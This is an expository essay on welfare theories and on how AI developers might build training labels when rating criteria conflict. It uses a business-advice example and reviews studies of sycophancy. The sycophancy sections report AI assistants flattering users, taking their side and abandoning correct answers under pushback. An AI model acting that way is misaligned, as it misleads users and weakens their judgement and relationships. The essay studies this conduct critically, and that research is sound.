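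Reflective equilibrium is most useful for excluding theories. A theory that counts Mallory's torture as harmless would need extraordinary support from elsewhere to remain acceptable. But several theories may still remain. Suppose someone has 20 firm judgements about cases, and hedonism and a desire theory each fit 17 of them but miss a different three. They can make either theory fit perfectly by giving up the three judgements it misses. Someone who objects strongly to the experience machine will probably choose the desire theory, while someone who feels strongly that remote wishes cannot benefit us may choose hedonism. Both can reason carefully and end up with consistent views.

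A group can also share a prejudice. If everyone who takes part has succeeded in a competitive profession, they may agree that achievement matters a great deal and find that all their principles support this view. Consulting people with very different lives would help reveal such a prejudice, but agreement among them could still reflect something they have in common.

### Two theories and the business advice

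More than one theory may survive, so the invented figures below illustrate how far two of them differ about the business advice. The figures assume that the business would fail within a year. The hedonist takes how far the person's average mood is above or below neutral each year and adds this up over five years. The desire theorist adds up the weights of the desires that the person satisfies. The person wants to have tried running a business (weight 5), to keep a steady income (3) and to stop wondering what to do (1).

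| Answer the person follows | Pleasure over five years | Desires satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| A: start the business | −1 + (4 × 2) = 7 | Tried it, stopped wondering: 6 |
| B: stay in the job | 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 | Steady income, stopped wondering: 4 |
| C: no clear advice, so stay and worry for a year | 0.5 + (4 × 1.5) = 6.5 | Steady income: 3 |
| D: test the business at weekends | 1 + (4 × 1.75) = 8 | Tried it, steady income: 8 |

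The two theories disagree about how to rank A and B, but both put D first and C last. A developer who could not choose between the theories could still apply the unanimity relation, this time to theories instead of frames, and train the assistant to prefer D to the other three answers and both A and B to C.

With more facts, the two theories could agree in more cases. If pride in having tried would lift the person's mood in each later year to 2.25 instead of 2, the total for A would rise to 8, and both theories would rank A above B. The developer could investigate this by tracking the moods of people whose businesses had failed.

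The agreement about D depends on the desire theorist's assumption that a few months of weekend work would satisfy the wish to have tried running a business. If the person meant quitting their job and committing fully to the business, D satisfies only the desire for a steady income, and its score on the desire theory falls from 8 to 3, level with C. The hedonist still ranks D first. The developer could ask the person which they meant, but someone who has just read the failure statistics may be more willing to say that weekends would count.

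## What a training label can report when criteria disagree

AI developers already collect ratings on which plausible criteria disagree. The best-studied case is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or take their side. In several recent experiments, people preferred sycophantic answers even though another measure suggested these answers served them worse. Whether the preference is a mistake depends largely on which other measure is used.

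### Users who prefer flattering answers

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people each imagined being the writer of a story from an online forum whose members judge who is in the wrong. Members had blamed the writer in every story used. Participants then read an AI answer that took the writer's side or agreed with the members. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds.

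In both experiments, people rated the flattering AI's answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use it again. But they were less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second.

The researchers' criterion was willingness to repair the relationship, which matters to the other person at least as much as to the user. It works fairly well for the forum stories, where many outsiders had blamed the poster. In the live experiment, nobody had established who was in the wrong, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. They had also instructed the comparison AI to treat the user's actions as unjustified. The flattering AI may therefore have discouraged apologies that users owed, or the comparison AI may have prompted apologies they didn't owe.

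Bernheim's narrower criterion, which counts only misunderstandings, doesn't settle this either. Participants called the flattering and critical AIs objective about equally often. Both groups were wrong, because the researchers had fixed each AI's opinion in advance.

In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with a flattering AI, a challenging AI and a neutral AI included for comparison, without knowing which was which. Of these, 54.6% said they would most want to keep talking to the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

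In another study, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations with one kind of AI over three weeks or had none. The results for the flattering AI, compared with the neutral one, depend on the measure:

| Measure | Result for the flattering AI |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | Higher |
| Finding the conversations helpful, and feeling better after them | Higher |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) |
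| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |
| Emotional well-being | No detectable difference |
| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference |

Only social satisfaction suggests that the flattering AI served people worse. The difference is small, and the researchers preregistered the measure as exploratory. The difference could also mean either that people's friendships became less rewarding or that people started judging the same friendships by a higher standard, as colostomy patients may judge their happiness by a new idea of normal.

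Ibrahim and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,099 people. Participants blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one conversation with the flattering AI than after one with the neutral AI. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding about apologies, since blame is different from willingness to make amends. But it is a reason to suspect that some of the earlier effect came from the critical AI.

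Accuracy is another possible criterion. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one AI model different instructions and tested how well it kept to correct answers when a simulated user pushed back. Its final accuracy was 81.9% when they told it to put accuracy above agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when they told it to put agreement above almost everything else. They then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version each. People rated the accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction.

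People seem to prefer an assistant that is worse on this criterion, although Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and a debate about the working week has no set of correct answers. In a second study, 198 people used the same versions to improve their emails, and the quality of the final emails did not detectably differ. The accurate version left people less confident in their policy opinions in 13.9% of discussions, against 3.6% for the version with no special instructions. Lower confidence is an improvement only if those people had been too confident before.

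Waiting does not necessarily reverse the preference. In the month-long trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, people at first rated the relationship-seeking AI 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, so a developer using later ratings would still favour the relationship-seeking AI, though by less. Helpfulness ratings showed no such gap, so they would give a developer little reason to favour either.

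### The standards that laboratories publish

The leading laboratories say they want more than users' immediate approval. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to behave. Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing and avoid encouraging them to rely on it when this isn't in their interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it.

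The criterion implied here is considered endorsement, but it is not the only one. To avoid imposing its own idea of a good life, Claude can draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. Askell and colleagues give examples: flattery and isolation are corrosive, moralising is disrespectful, and honesty and support for a person's growth show care. Like Hausman's platitudes, these are modest claims about what is good for people. Askell and colleagues also want people to leave a conversation feeling better off, which is closer to an immediate rating.

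The three standards can conflict. In the three-week study, people felt better after talking to the flattering AI, though flattery would count as bad under the platitudes. Someone might also, after long reflection, endorse having Claude as their only confidant. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give such a person emotional support while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support. That is sensible, but it relies on a view about friendship as well as on the person's endorsement.

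OpenAI puts more weight on what users ask for. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI intends to optimise answers for user benefit, not revenue or time on the site that does not benefit the user. Within safety limits, users can change most of the model's default behaviour. The model can adjust its tone from context, but it should depart from defaults such as objectivity only when someone explicitly asks. OpenAI also wants its models to help users make their own best decisions and to give critical feedback when appropriate.

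This comes close to consumer sovereignty with some protection against hidden influences. It needs a further standard, because someone has to decide which time on the site is beneficial and when criticism is appropriate. OpenAI accepts that greater intelligence would not by itself determine which trade-offs a model should make between values.

Both companies' standards count against C, the evasive answer. Askell and colleagues say that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and an evasive answer does little to help someone decide. The standards help much less in ranking A and B, because an honest, caring adviser could encourage or warn the person, and the person might endorse either answer on reflection.

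### Trusting one condition

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but a developer still has to turn conflicting ratings into training data. The simplest method is to keep the ratings from one condition and discard the rest. In the business case, the developer would label B as better than A if they trust the informed rating, and A as better than B otherwise. C ranks below both whichever condition they choose.

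This method is easy and clear, and it works well when there is a good reason to trust the condition, as when a shopper has checked the television's resolution. But it discards the disagreement, so anyone who later inspects the data will find a label that looks certain and no sign that two other ratings existed.

A general standard of quality can also leave a particular concern almost unaddressed. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 360 prompts designed to invite answers that take over a user's judgement. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and selected those scored highest by a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection changed the share of answers that took over the user's judgement only slightly. A developer who cares about this problem probably needs labels that record it. Those labels would need a criterion too, and in this experiment another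 AI model classified which answers took over the user's judgement.

### Averaging and ties

A developer who averages the ratings can record that two-thirds of them favour A. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this share corresponds to a gap of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

This seems to preserve the uncertainty, but the next stage of training can remove most of it. As well as rewarding high scores, developers usually penalise the assistant for departing from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is to multiply the original odds of giving A instead of B by:

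e^(gap / β)

Suppose the original model gave A and B equally often. With β = 1, the trained model gives A twice as often as B, which matches the ratings. With β = 0.1, it gives A 2^10 = 1,024 times as often, so it almost always advises the person to start the business, even though nobody has learned anything new about them.

The developer could record a tie instead. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for ties, and Liu, Ge and Zhu applied the extension to reward models in 2024. It adds a threshold, t, which an answer's lead has to overcome:

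P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) − t))

The probability of preferring B has the same form with A and B exchanged, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. If t = 1 and the two scores are equal, the rater prefers A 27% of the time, prefers B 27% of the time, and reports a tie the other 46%. Training on a tie moves the scores of A and B closer together.

A tie label is correct for two answers that differ only in wording, but it misdescribes the business advice. If A and B were exactly equally good, a small improvement to A, such as a useful tip about registering the business, would make it better than B. But after reading the failure statistics, the person would still prefer B to the improved A. A tie label would record their strong, conflicting opinions as indifference.

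### Keeping only unanimous pairs

The developer can keep only the pairs on which all the criteria agree. The data then record that A and B each beat C, but include no comparison between A and B. This avoids teaching a contested judgement as fact, although criteria with correlated errors can still agree on a wrong answer.

Keeping only unanimous pairs also removes many of the cases for which people most need good advice. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has 9,000 pairs about routine questions and 1,000 about careers and relationships. If the criteria agree on 95% of the routine pairs and 30% of the others, the developer keeps 8,550 routine pairs and 300 others. The share about careers and relationships falls from 10% to about 3.4%, and those that remain are mostly easy, such as a thoughtful answer against an evasive one. If the developer also tests the reward model only on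 unanimous pairs, it may appear very accurate because the test omits the hard questions too.

If the developer leaves out a pair, the reward model still scores A and B based on what it learned elsewhere, so the omission does not make the model neutral about them. If the more encouraging answer usually won in the unanimous pairs about recipes and exercise plans, the model may also favour encouraging answers about risky businesses.

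The assistant shouldn't necessarily abstain by giving a vague answer either, because the person ranks the evasive answer last in every condition. The developer could make better use of the contested pair by writing a new answer that explains the disagreement and asking the person to compare it with A and B in all three conditions. If the new answer wins every time, the developer has a unanimous label on a hard question, and if it doesn't, the developer learns that people don't always want the disagreement explained.

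### Storing a label for each criterion

The developer can also keep all three ratings and train a reward model that gives each answer a separate score for each condition. The table uses the invented values for A and B from the earlier discussion of weights and adds invented values for C.

| Answer | At once | After the statistics | A year later | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
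| A | 8 | 4 | 7 | 6.33 | 1.70 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.67 | 0.47 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 | 0.47 |

To use the disagreement in training, the developer can subtract a penalty for it:

reward = average − k × standard deviation

With k = 0, A gets the highest reward. With k = 1, B gets the highest, at 5.20 to A's 4.63. A and B switch places when k is about 0.54, and C comes last with either penalty. The data are the same throughout, so the choice between A and B depends on how heavily the developer penalizes disagreement.

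In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed a related method in which a reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. A developer can use this range to spot a conflict that a single score would hide, but it is easy to misread. A reward model can be uncertain because it has seen few examples, or because informed people prefer B and people looking back prefer A. More examples of the same kind will usually help in the first case but not in the second.

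Collecting the ratings takes the most work. Suppose a developer has immediate ratings for every pair, informed ratings for 5% and hindsight ratings for 1%. The developer can train each score only on the pairs that have the relevant rating, while all three scores draw on what the model has learned about language. This is a reasonable way to use partial labels, but the hindsight score then depends on the few people who came back after a year. If people whose businesses failed were less likely to return, the score would be too favourable to A, and the model would apply that error to everyone.

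Of the four methods, storing separate labels loses the least information, and a developer can later derive the results of the other three from those labels. The developer still has to choose which score the assistant should follow.

### A conditional certificate

A developer who has to settle on one label can still issue a conditional certificate that states what the label depends on. The certificate would list the label, the reference condition, the error the developer claims to have removed, the goal taken as fixed, and the evidence that would overturn the label.

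In the business advice example, suppose the person would risk a lower income only if the chance of ending up worse off is below 50%. With the chances of success used earlier, they would accept the risk because they think it is 40%, but it is really 70%, which is above their limit.

| Part of the certificate | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | B is better than A |
| Reference condition | Rating after reading the failure statistics and passing a quiz on them |
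| Error removed | The belief that the chance of success is 60%, when it is 30% |
| Goal taken as fixed | A less than 50% chance of earning less than the job pays |
| What would overturn it | Evidence that similar businesses succeed more than half the time, or that the person would accept a 70% risk |

Someone can check each of these entries without first agreeing that B is better for the person. The certificate supports only the claim that B serves this goal better given these facts. Another developer could write a certificate for A that fixes the goal as having tried to run a business and uses the hindsight rating as its reference condition. Both certificates could be correct, because they concern different goals.

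Applying the same form to the experiments on flattery quickly shows the weak points. For the live conversations about personal conflicts, the goal would be repairing the relationship, and evidence that the participant had done nothing wrong would overturn the label. For the three-week study, the goal would be satisfaction with one's social life, and evidence that people had only raised their standards would at least weaken the label.

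*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary preference data cannot supply the missing entries. A record that someone put their career before their relationships looks the same whether they were ambitious or under pressure from others. The paper argues for AI systems that represent the reasons behind people's choices in a more structured form and distinguish lasting values from addictions and passing fads. That would help with the entry for the goal, but deciding that a particular wish is a fad rather than a value is another judgement, and the certificate should record who made it.

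A certificate has no effect on the model unless the developer uses it in training. The developer could give the reward model the stated goal along with the question, so that it learns that B is better for someone with this attitude to risk, not for everyone who asks about starting a business. The developer should also write down the goal before seeing the ratings, since it is easy to find a goal afterwards that justifies the answer one prefers. This record matters even more when an AI model supplies the judgement. Smart and colleagues warn that replacing human raters with AI judges could remove ways for people to contest the values built into these systems.

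### Letting the user choose the criterion

If a certificate depends on a goal, the developer could let the user choose the goal. An assistant might ask whether the user wants advice that fits their present enthusiasm, advice they would accept after studying the risks, or advice they will probably be glad of later. People want different things from an adviser, and most know far more about their own lives than a developer does. Asking also shows users the criterion, so they can object to it. Even if they choose badly, respect for their autonomy is a reason to follow their choice.

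The usual objection is that they make this choice in a frame, like any other meta-choice. The developer has to decide how to describe the options, which to list first and which to preselect, and the pension study showed that a default can matter a great deal.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough to prevent the harms of flattery, because most of their participants still chose the flattering style after trying all three. This is also evidence against offering a choice of criterion, but it is weaker. The participants were choosing which AI to keep talking to after three short exchanges with each, and nobody told them what disadvantages each style might have for them. They might have chosen differently if someone had asked whose advice their assistant should be trained to give.

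Many people would probably choose the same criterion whenever the developer asked. For the rest, the developer has to decide which of their judgements to trust, even if they choose the criterion themselves in a settings menu. Suppose someone calmly asks an assistant to challenge them, then switches it to "take my side" during an argument with their partner. The developer can trust the angry choice by applying the switch at once, or the calm one by delaying the switch until the next morning.
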